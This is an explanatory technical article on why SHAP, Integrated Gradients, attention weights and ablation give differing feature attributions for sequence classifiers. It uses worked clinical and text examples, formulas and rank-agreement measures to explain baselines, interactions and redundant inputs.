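# Agreement and disagreement between SHAP, Integrated Gradients, attention weights and ablation in explaining sequence classifiers

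## What the four methods compute

A sequence classifier is a neural network that reads an ordered series of inputs, such as a sentence, a hospital record or a motion sensor trace, and assigns the series to one of several classes. The network outputs a score for each class but doesn't explain it, which makes it harder to defend a decision or find out why a model fails. The usual remedy is feature attribution, which gives each input a number, called its attribution, for its share in one prediction.

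SHAP, Integrated Gradients (IG), attention weights and ablation are four common ways to score the inputs to a model's prediction. They often rank the inputs differently for the same prediction. Some of this disagreement is approximation error, but much of it arises because the four formulas measure different quantities.

### The inputs and the models

Take a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying from three hours of measurements.

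| Hour | Heart rate | Lactate | Systolic pressure | Creatinine | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 1.1 | 124 | 0.9 | 37.1 |
| 2 | 97 | 1.9 | 112 | 1.0 | 37.9 |
| 3 | 118 | 4.2 | 91 | 1.4 | 38.6 |

Each of the fifteen cells is one input. Real records have the same layout but are longer and have gaps. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes from laboratory results and diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital stays. A sentence can also be laid out as a table. Its rows are tokens (words or pieces of words), and its columns are the coordinates of each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the network. A single embedding coordinate means nothing to a reader, so researchers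 usually add up the scores in each row and report one number per token. The columns of the patient record are meaningful, so a score for "lactate in hour 3" is more useful than one for "hour 3".

A recurrent network processes the rows in order, updating a state vector at each one. In the most common kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the state $h_t$ at hour $t$ is a nonlinear function of the current row and the previous state $h_{t-1}$, and learned gates control how much older content stays in a separate memory cell. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second LSTM that runs from the last row to the first. A linear layer then turns the final state, or an average of all the states, into class scores.

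A temporal convolutional network slides short learned filters along the time axis, so each new value combines a few nearby time steps, and stacks several such layers. It keeps no running state. The filters usually cover only the current and earlier time steps, and the spacing between filter points doubles with each layer. With filters of width three and spacings of 1, 2 and 4, one value in the third layer depends on 15 time steps. The class scores come from the values at the last step or from their average over time.

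A transformer compares all rows with one another at once. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position, collects them in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and forms

$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad O=AV,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Row $i$ of the attention matrix $A$ holds non-negative weights that sum to one, and the output for position $i$ is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in "heads" with separate parameters. It adds the result to what came in (the residual connection) and passes every position through a small feed-forward network. Classifiers often put an extra classification token in front of the sequence and read the class scores off its last representation.

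### Ablation and the baseline

The most direct way to find out what an input contributes is to take it away and run the model again. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output for the class of interest, usually a probability. Leave-one-out gives input $i$ the score

$$\text{LOO}_i=F(x)-F(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the record without input $i$ and with everything else in place. For the fifteen-cell record this takes sixteen runs. A positive score means that the input raised the probability.

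A network built for fifteen numbers cannot run on fourteen, however, so a removed input has to be replaced with something else, called the baseline. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, replaced each word in turn with the token for unknown words. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, also lists padding tokens, mask tokens, all-zero embeddings, average embeddings and random text as baselines for text. According to the notes, the choice can change the scores dramatically. In the patient record, a heart rate of zero means cardiac arrest, but if the developers first rescaled every column to have mean zero, it means an average heart rate. A "zero baseline" can therefore mean either, depending on the paper.

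Ablation can also remove several inputs together. The score for a group $G$ is $F(x)-F(x_{\setminus G})$, where $G$ may be an hour, a column or a whole input category such as all laboratory tests. A group's score need not equal the sum of its members' scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a user study with a made-up sickness score that is 2 when a patient has both fever and cough, 5 with only one of them and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, removing either symptom raises the sickness score from 2 to 5, so leave-one-out gives each symptom −3. Removing both lowers the sickness score from 2 to 0, so the pair gets +2.

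Many studies instead use the word "ablation" to mean removing an input from every example in a test set and recording how far the accuracy falls. Accuracy can stay the same even when the predicted probabilities change a good deal, as when a removal lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.60 in a two-class problem. Removing an input that drives the model's mistakes may even raise the accuracy, although that input will score highly in single predictions. A related test shuffles one input's values among the examples instead of inserting a baseline. *Algorithm Descriptions*, from the open-source attribution library Captum, notes that shuffling gives meaningful scores only for a batch of examples. All of these tests leave the trained model unchanged, unlike experiments that train a new model without the input.

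### SHAP

Leave-one-out tries an input only in the company of all the others. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, tries it in every possible company:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. Equivalently, suppose we start with all inputs absent and switch them on one at a time. Then $\phi_i$ is the change in output when input $i$ is switched on, averaged over all possible orders. In the sickness example, fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes after cough, so its Shapley value is +1. Cough also gets +1, whereas leave-one-out gave both symptoms negative scores. The two Shapley values add up to the patient's score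 of 2.

SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's name for Shapley values applied to model predictions. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers account for the whole output, and an absent input gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, that input's number doesn't fall.

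The theorem fixes the weights in the formula but not $v(S)$, which again depends on what replaces the absent inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several options. The replacements can come from a single baseline, from baselines drawn at random, or from the values that typically occur with the inputs still present. Each option yields a different Shapley value. Using a fixed value or values from unrelated patients can create records that no patient would have, such as a lactate of 4.2 with a wholly normal blood pressure. Conditioning on the present inputs avoids this, but it takes more computation and can give credit to variables the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi found this with a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten variables. The ignored variables received credit because they correlate with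 the ones in use.

The Shapley sum is also hard to compute exactly because it covers every subset of the inputs. Fifteen inputs have 32,768 subsets, and two days of hourly data on five measurements give 240 inputs, which have more subsets than any computer could run through. Practitioners therefore estimate the sum. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 estimators, sorted by how they remove inputs and how they approximate the sum.

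KernelSHAP requires only the ability to run the model. It draws subsets, runs the model on each with the absent inputs filled in, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from $n$ indicators of which inputs were present. The coefficients are the attributions. They are Shapley values because of the weight each subset carries in the regression,

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

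With five inputs, a subset of one or four carries a weight of 0.2 and a subset of two or three a weight of 0.067, so nearly empty and nearly full records count most. The estimate improves as the number of subsets grows, but slowly enough that run time becomes a problem. Fan and colleagues put the time needed to explain 137,778 mortality predictions this way at about 300 hours, or eight seconds each.

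### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. Computing the gradients for all inputs takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but the gradient at $x$ alone can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, but it stops rising at $x=1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and $x$ looks irrelevant.

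Their method collects gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, the full rise. In practice, one averages the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line and multiplies by $x_i-x_i'$. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they used up to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system.

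IG attributions sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. If the computed sum is far from this difference, $m$ is too small. Completeness holds for any baseline, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Because of the factor $x_i-x_i'$, an input that equals its baseline always scores zero. For example, if the baseline is an average patient, an average temperature scores zero however the model uses temperature. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline, but neither it nor most points on the path from it to a real word's embedding correspond to a word.

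### The versions of SHAP that use gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, dealt with the choice of baseline by averaging IG over baselines drawn from the training data $D$:

$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

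Expected gradients, which software libraries offer as GradientSHAP, picks a baseline at random, picks a random point on the line from there to the input, takes the gradient at that point, multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline, and repeats. Captum's version also adds random noise to the input. With one fixed baseline and no noise, GradientSHAP is a noisier way of computing IG. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) observes that with many baselines, the scores account for the gap between the prediction and an average reference output, not the gap to any one reference case.

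Despite its name, GradientSHAP gets closer to expected gradients as it draws more samples. More samples bring it closer to the Shapley values that KernelSHAP estimates only under two assumptions stated in Captum's documentation: the inputs are independent, and the explanation is linear between input and baseline.

DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values quickly by building on DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation on the input with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences back through the network. For many of a network's simple parts, such as linear maps and activation functions with one input, the Shapley values have an exact formula. DeepSHAP divides each part's Shapley values by the change in its inputs to get multipliers, then chains these from the output back to the input. This takes one forward and one backward pass per baseline. However, the chain rule of calculus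 does not hold for finite differences, and the result approximates the Shapley values of a linearised network. DeepLIFT can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP are three estimators with different errors, so readers of a study that reports "SHAP values" need to know which one it used.

### Attention weights

A model with attention computes its attention weights anyway, on the way to the prediction. Reading them off costs nothing and requires no baseline.

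The simplest case is an LSTM with one attention layer on top, the design that Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, used for sentiment and sentence-pair tasks. Each state gets a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted average of the states goes to the classifier:

$$u_t=w^\top\tanh(Wh_t+b),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_s e^{u_s}},\qquad c=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t.$$

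For the patient record, attention gives three weights, one per hour, and none for lactate. The weight $\alpha_3$ does not reflect hour 3 alone, because the state $h_3$ also carries information from hours 1 and 2. A standard temporal convolutional network has no attention layer, so it has no attention weights.

Transformers have the reverse problem. The model in Abnar and Zuidema's main experiment has 6 layers of 8 heads, which makes 48 attention matrices and, for a sentence of 20 tokens, 19,200 weights. Their attention rollout condenses these into one number per token. It averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix $W^{(l)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

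$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 W^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}.$$

The classification token's row of $R$ is the explanation. Each entry is a sum over all paths from one input token to the classification token, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

Suppose there are two layers and two words, $a$ and $b$. After the mixing step, the classification token's weights in layer 2 are 0.6 on itself, 0.25 on $a$ and 0.15 on $b$, so the last layer alone ranks $a$ first. In layer 1, the weights on $b$ are 0.3 from the classification token, 0.4 from $a$ and 0.9 from $b$ itself, and the corresponding weights on $a$ are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. The rollout score of $b$ is then 0.6·0.3 + 0.25·0.4 + 0.15·0.9 = 0.415, and the same calculation gives $a$ 0.225. Rollout therefore ranks $b$ first, and it credits $b$ with much of what the last layer took from position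 $a$.

Rollout treats the network as if attention were all there is to it. Value vectors, normalisation and feed-forward layers drop out, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly reads the result as a description of exchange through attention, as distinct from the exact course of the hidden states. Rollout also returns the same scores whichever class one asks about. This last point was one of the complaints of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Their gradient-weighted attention starts from the class of interest and passes a relevance score $R^{(l)}$ back to each attention matrix, layer by layer, with a rule that keeps the total constant. It then multiplies this entry by entry with the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, sets negative products to zero and averages over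 heads:

$$\bar A^{(l)}=I+\operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\bigl(\nabla A^{(l)}\odot R^{(l)}\bigr)^{+}.$$

The product of these matrices over all layers replaces the $R$ used in rollout. An attention weight counts only if a larger weight would raise the score of the class being explained. The method discards every negative product, so it does not show evidence against that class.

### Requirements side by side

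The run counts for IG, GradientSHAP and single-input ablation follow Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*; the remaining entries follow from the definitions above.

| Method | Baseline | Gradients | Model runs for one prediction | Signed | Scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | One or many | No | One per sampled subset and baseline | Yes | Output minus mean baseline output |
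| GradientSHAP | Many | Yes | One forward and backward pass per sample | Yes | The same, approximately |
| DeepSHAP | Many | Yes, modified | One forward and backward pass per baseline | Yes | Output minus mean baseline output |
| IG | One | Yes | One forward and backward pass per step | Yes | Output minus baseline output |
| Attention, single layer | None | No | One | No | 1 |
| Attention rollout | None | No | One | No | 1, counting the classification token's own share |
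| Gradient-weighted attention | None | Yes | One forward and backward pass, plus the relevance pass | No | No fixed total |
| Leave-one-out | One | No | One per input, plus one | Yes | No fixed total |
| Group ablation | One | No | One per group, plus one | Yes | No fixed total |
| Accuracy loss | One, or shuffled values | No | Does not apply: one pass over the test set per input, plus one | Yes | No fixed total |

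### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. Suppose staff order lactate tests more often for patients who worry them, and the mortality model's prediction has come to depend on whether a test exists, whatever its result. Most doctors would accept an explanation that points to the lactate value of 4.2, although it would be wrong about the model. A faithful explanation would point to the timing of the order and would look like a malfunction.

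Researchers do not always separate plausibility from faithfulness when they evaluate methods. Chefer and colleagues tested their method on text by checking whether it found the passages that human annotators had marked as the grounds for a decision. This tests only plausibility unless the model decides on the same grounds as the annotators. Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgments, but their participants knew the complete rule behind the sickness score, so a match was also some evidence that SHAP reflected the rule. Visual appeal is a particularly poor guide to faithfulness. The Bau Lab notes describe an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) in which guided backpropagation, a popular way of highlighting image regions, produced similar pictures for a trained network and for one with random weights.

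### Measuring agreement

Comparing two methods requires a measure of how similar their rankings are. Suppose IG and leave-one-out give these hypothetical scores to the five measurements of hour 3. The measurements are ranked by the absolute value of their scores.

| Input | IG | Rank | Leave-one-out | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.30 | 1 | +0.15 | 2 |
| Heart rate | +0.20 | 2 | −0.18 | 1 |
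| Systolic pressure | −0.12 | 3 | −0.02 | 5 |
| Creatinine | +0.08 | 4 | +0.09 | 3 |
| Temperature | +0.04 | 5 | +0.05 | 4 |

Kendall's tau measures how similarly two methods order pairs of inputs. Five inputs form ten pairs, and the two methods order seven of them the same way. They reverse the other three, which are lactate and heart rate, pressure and creatinine, and pressure and temperature. Tau is the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs, or (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Neely and colleagues compute tau for each test example and report the mean, as is common in the literature on attention.

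Spearman's rho uses the distances between ranks, here 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares sum to 8, and

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\cdot 8}{5\,(5^2-1)}=0.6.$$

Rho and tau both range from −1 to 1, but the same pair of rankings may produce a rho of 0.6 in one paper and a tau of 0.4 in another.

Top-*k* overlap compares only the *k* highest-ranked inputs. The top three under IG are lactate, heart rate and pressure, and under leave-one-out they are heart rate, lactate and creatinine, so the overlap is 2/3. With *k* = 2 the overlap is perfect. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) defines sign agreement as the fraction of the top *k* inputs that are in both lists and have the same sign. Only lactate qualifies, because heart rate raises the risk under IG and lowers it under leave-one-out, so the value for *k* = 3 is 1/3.

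Attention weights have no sign, so sign agreement does not apply to them, and anyone comparing them with the other methods has to decide how to treat those methods' negative scores. A token that counts strongly against the class ranks near the top by absolute value but at the bottom by signed value. With the signed values in the table, rho drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and tau does not change.

Short lists also make agreement look stronger than it is. Two random rankings of five inputs share on average 60% of their top three, so an overlap of 2/3 is hardly better than chance. About a quarter of such pairs have a tau of 0.4 or more.

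## Where the formulas force agreement and where they allow disagreement

For a linear model, Shapley values, IG and leave-one-out give the same scores if they use the same baseline. Let the model be $F(x)=b+\sum_i w_ix_i$ and the baseline be $x'$. Leave-one-out replaces $x_i$ with $x'_i$, which changes the output by $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$. This change is the same whichever other inputs are present, so its average over all orders of adding the inputs is also $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$. That average is the Shapley value for a single baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi call "baseline Shapley". The gradient is $w_i$ at every point between the baseline and the input, so IG also gives $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$.

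The identity still holds if each input first passes through its own smooth function $g_i$, so that $F(x)=b+\sum_i g_i(x_i)$. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and ablation then all give $g_i(x_i)-g_i(x'_i)$. Neither this identity nor the others below apply to attention weights, because attention weights have no baseline and don't add up to a change in the output.

A classifier's last step can make the methods disagree even when every earlier step is linear. Logistic regression adds weighted inputs to get the log-odds of a class, then converts them into a probability with a nonlinear function. Suppose the log-odds are 3 at the baseline, one input adds 1.5 and another subtracts 2, so the log-odds for the full record are 2.5.

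| Output explained | Method | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | All three | +1.5 | −2 |
| Probability | Baseline Shapley | +0.115 | −0.143 |
| Probability | IG | +0.085 | −0.114 |
| Probability | Leave-one-out | +0.193 | −0.065 |

By absolute value, leave-one-out now ranks the first input highest, while the other two methods rank the second highest. This happens because the probability curve flattens as it nears 1. Removing the first input lowers the log-odds from 2.5 to 1, where the curve is steep, while removing the second raises them to 4.5, where it is nearly flat. All three methods still give the same signed order, as they do for any increasing function of a weighted sum. Explaining log-odds with one method and probabilities with another can therefore produce disagreement unrelated to the methods.

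### Multilinear models

IG and baseline Shapley agree with each other on a much wider class of models than leave-one-out agrees with either. A function is multilinear if it is linear in each input while the others stay fixed, so it is a sum of products such as $3x_1x_2$ or $-x_1x_2x_4$ in which no input is raised to a power above one. The two methods coincide on every sum of a multilinear and an additive function, a class that Sun and Sundararajan (2011) studied in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*.

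Shapley values and IG agree on multilinear functions when they use the same baseline. The inputs can be rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and the record to be explained is 1 everywhere, and the function stays multilinear. Both methods treat a sum term by term, so it is enough to check a single product $c\,x_1x_2\cdots x_k$. The Shapley calculation switches the inputs on one at a time, and the product stays at 0 until the last of its $k$ inputs is on. Each input comes last in $1/k$ of the orders, so each gets $c/k$. On IG's straight line, all inputs have the same value $\alpha$, so the gradient with respect to each is $c\,\alpha^{k-1}$, which also averages to $c/k$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out gives each input all of $c$, since removing any one of them takes the product to 0.

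*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) extends the class a little. On the rescaled inputs, each product may apply the same differentiable function to all its members, as in $e^{x_1}e^{x_2}$, and the model may be a sum of such products. Swapping two members of a product doesn't change its value, so both methods must split its total equally among its members. Hama and colleagues call these interactions "still quite special", because all members of a product must be interchangeable.

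Trained sequence classifiers rarely meet this condition. An LSTM multiplies two nonlinear functions of the current row, one of which is a gate. In a transformer, one position can enter the same product twice. For example, with a single number at each position and no softmax, position 2's contribution to position 1 is the query, computed from $x_1$, times the key and the value, both computed from $x_2$. Up to a constant, that is $x_1x_2^2$.

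### Splitting an interaction

With both inputs at 1 and the baseline at 0, $f=x_1x_2^2$ is about the simplest function on which all three methods differ.

The Shapley calculation runs the model only on mixtures of the record and the baseline, so $x_2$ is always 0 or 1. At those two values $x_2^2$ equals $x_2$, and the exponent is invisible. The output rises from 0 to 1 when the second of the two inputs comes on, whichever that is, so each gets 1/2. IG does pick up the exponent. At the point $\alpha$ on the line, the gradients are $\alpha^2$ for $x_1$ and $2\alpha^2$ for $x_2$, and the integrals are

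$$\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13,\qquad \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac23.$$

Leave-one-out gives 1 and 1, because removing either input takes the output to 0.

IG likewise divides any product of powers in proportion to the exponents, and Shapley divides it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that, under mild continuity conditions, the way a gradient-based method divides single products of powers determines its scores for every analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series).

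There is no neutral way to decide between 1/2 and 2/3. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the uniqueness theorems for Baseline Shapley and IG. Both methods are linear in the model, give a score of zero to any input the model ignores, treat interchangeable inputs alike and do not depend on units of measurement. Baseline Shapley is the only method with these properties that also satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as an input rises, raising that input never lowers its score. IG is the only method with these properties that instead satisfies proportionality, which requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the input values.

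IG and baseline Shapley each break a rule that the other satisfies. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $x_1=5$ and $x_2=1$, Sundararajan and Najmi get scores of 180 and 36 from IG, which match the 5 to 1 ratio of the inputs, and 170 and 46 from baseline Shapley, which do not. IG breaks demand monotonicity on $\min(x_1,x_2)$, where it gives the whole output to the smaller input. With $x_1=1$, raising $x_2$ from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the output but drops the IG score of $x_2$ from 0.9 to 0, while its baseline Shapley score rises from 0.45 to 0.5. The drop is defensible if one thinks of the smaller input as the bottleneck, but it also means that a small change in a record can reverse IG's ranking.

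DeepSHAP's attributions, like DeepLIFT's, depend on how the network computes its output. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first and then multiplies the result by $x_3$, DeepSHAP assigns half of the credit to $x_3$ and a quarter to each of the others. If the network computes $x_2x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets half instead.

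### Redundant inputs

The largest gap between leave-one-out and the other two methods opens when inputs can stand in for each other. Consider

$$f=0.6\,(x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)+0.2\,x_3,$$

again with all inputs at 1 and the baseline at 0. The bracket is 1 if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, as with two words in a review that each suffice to mark it as negative. The function is multilinear, so IG and baseline Shapley must agree. In half of all orders $x_1$ comes on before $x_2$ and adds 0.6; in the other half it comes later and adds nothing.

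| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input added to the empty baseline | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Baseline Shapley and IG | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Leave-one-out reverses the ranking. When tied inputs share a rank, the rank correlation between the last two rows is −1, even though every number in the table is correct for $f$. Removing $x_1$ alone leaves the output at 0.8, but removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together lowers it by 0.6, three times the effect of removing $x_3$. An input can therefore have a leave-one-out score of zero even when the model relies heavily on the information that input carries, which is a practical problem for any test that removes inputs from a trained model.

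Adding copies also lowers the Shapley and IG scores, because $k$ interchangeable inputs that share the 0.6 get $0.6/k$ each. With three copies, each ties with $x_3$, and with four, each scores below it, even though the model's dependence on what the copies have in common hasn't changed.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) explains the differences in the table by splitting the output into main effects, which belong to one input each, and interactions, which arise only when several inputs are present together. In the example, the main effects are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have an interaction of −0.6. Adding an input to the empty baseline measures only its main effect. The Shapley value adds an equal share of every interaction the input takes part in, here −0.3, while leave-one-out adds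 each interaction in full, here −0.6. Leave-one-out therefore subtracts the whole overlap from both redundant inputs, and its scores add up to too little. When inputs only work together, as in $x_1x_2^2$, it credits the whole joint effect to both, and its scores add up to too much.

A word's effect when added alone to the baseline can even differ in sign from its Shapley value and leave-one-out score. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a language model trained on film reviews the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On a scale from −1 to 1, the model scored the sentence at 0.81 and the baseline at 0.54. Adding only the word "but" to the baseline lowered the score. Its Shapley value and leave-one-out score were both positive, because "but" interacts positively with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

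In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) applied the same analysis to fourteen methods, including IG, DeepSHAP and leave-one-out. They found that each method computes a weighted sum of single-input effects and interactions, and that the methods differ mainly in the weights. In their example, a scene classifier scores a study room as 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. When all three objects are present, Shapley assigns the book 3⅔ and leave-one-out assigns it 5.

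Deng and colleagues also propose three rules for fair attribution: an input should get all of its own effect, only the inputs in an interaction should share its effect, and their shares should add up to the whole interaction. Shapley values and IG satisfy all three. Leave-one-out breaks the third, since its three scores in the study room example sum to 9 for an output of 5. But the rules don't specify how large each share should be, so IG and Shapley values can satisfy them and still disagree about $x_1x_2^2$. The rules also assume that the aim is to divide up the output. Someone who wants to know what happens if one word disappears doesn't need shares, because leave-one-out measures that change exactly.

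### The choice of baseline

Every identity so far assumes a shared baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the baseline among five choices that define an attribution method. The others are how to represent absence, which path to integrate along, how to perturb the input, and which quantity to conserve when passing scores back through a network. They argue that papers should report all five because every method makes such assumptions.

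The baseline affects the attributions even for a linear model. Suppose the log-odds of death rise by 0.02 for each beat per minute of heart rate and by 0.3 for each unit of lactate, and the patient has a heart rate of 118 and a lactate of 4.2.

| Baseline | Heart rate | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| An average patient (80 and 1.2) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| The same patient two hours earlier (88 and 1.1) | 0.60 | 0.93 |

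Shapley, IG and leave-one-out agree perfectly within each row, but the ranking reverses between the first row and the second. A study that ran IG with a zero baseline and SHAP with average patients would record this reversal as a disagreement between IG and SHAP.

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that much of the reported disagreement arises because the methods measure different effects, so their scores need not agree. They sort the methods into four groups. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input. Methods such as gradient-times-input, which multiplies the gradient at the record by the input values, measure each input's contribution relative to an implicit baseline of zero. IG and DeepLIFT measure it relative to a baseline the user picks. DeepSHAP and expected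 gradients measure it relative to the average prediction.

Koenen and Wright start with COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants on which earlier work had found strong disagreement. They reproduced the disagreement when they compared the rankings of features within single predictions. When they instead correlated each feature's scores across defendants, the methods agreed well, except for plain gradients. As in the linear example, both results can be true because a new baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. This shift can reorder the features within one person but doesn't change the correlation of a feature's scores across people.

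They then trained 200 networks for each setting on synthetic data with known effects. With standardised inputs, IG, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients all correlated strongly with the true contributions, but plain gradients did not. In a further simulation, the task was to identify which half of the 20 inputs mattered. Plain gradients did this very well, and almost perfectly for linear effects. Unlike the other scores, a gradient does not vanish when an input is close to its baseline.

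The simulations support a narrower claim than Koenen and Wright's conclusion that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. They acknowledge that their data had no interactions or correlated inputs and that they trained only dense networks. In an additive model, methods that divide up the output can differ on little except the baseline. In the redundancy example, the methods share one baseline, yet their rank correlation is −1. Language is full of interactions, as "bad, but" shows, so matching the baselines of two methods is a necessary first step in comparing them on text but may not make them agree.

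### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

With a set of background records instead of a single baseline, marginal Shapley values, which some papers call interventional, use all the records to fill in absent inputs. Conditional, or observational, values use only those that match the inputs still present. In the notation of the Shapley formula,

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

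where $\bar S$ is the set of absent inputs and $X$ is a random record.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values coincide if the inputs are statistically independent, but can differ otherwise. Fumagalli and colleagues show that for a linear model, marginal Shapley values equal baseline Shapley values with the average record as the baseline, however strongly the inputs correlate, but conditional values equal these baseline values only if the inputs are also independent.

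Sundararajan and Najmi give an extreme case of the difference between conditional and baseline Shapley values. A model computes $F=y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. Nearly all records have $x=1$, with $y$ equal to 1 or 2 equally often, so the average output is 2.5. One very rare record has $x=5$ and $y=5$, and an output of 25. The conditional method explains that record by calculating how the expected output changes as each input becomes known. Since no other record has $x=5$, knowing $x$ fixes $y$, and the expected output rises from 2.5 to 25. Knowing $y$ first has the same effect. Whichever input comes first therefore gets the full 22.5 and the other gets nothing, so each gets 11.25 when the two orders are averaged. Baseline Shapley gives $x$ zero because the model ignores it.

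Ordinary correlation produces a milder version of this effect. Let the model output be $x_1$ alone, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be standardised, normally distributed and correlated at 0.9. When both equal 1, the conditional Shapley values are 0.55 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for the unused $x_2$, while the marginal Shapley values are 1 and 0. Leave-one-out with conditional replacement gives 0.1 and 0, because $x_2$ predicts the missing $x_1$ well. A conditional method can therefore make an input look redundant even when the model uses no other input.

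Continuous data can also give all inputs the same conditional score, whatever the model does. This happens when every value in a record is unique in the dataset, as precise laboratory results often are, because any one value then identifies the record. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to their diabetes data would make all ten scores identical. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

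Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault to credit an input the model doesn't use. Hama and colleagues prefer conditional methods, partly because they avoid impossible records and partly because of redlining, where a lender's model leaves out a protected characteristic but uses something closely tied to it. A method that credits the unused characteristic can reveal this. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the same kind of audit but worry that the auditor will wrongly conclude that the model uses a variable it never reads. Conditional values reflect what information the output carries, while marginal values reflect what the model computes, so marginal values are better for judging faithfulness, even though they involve impossible records.

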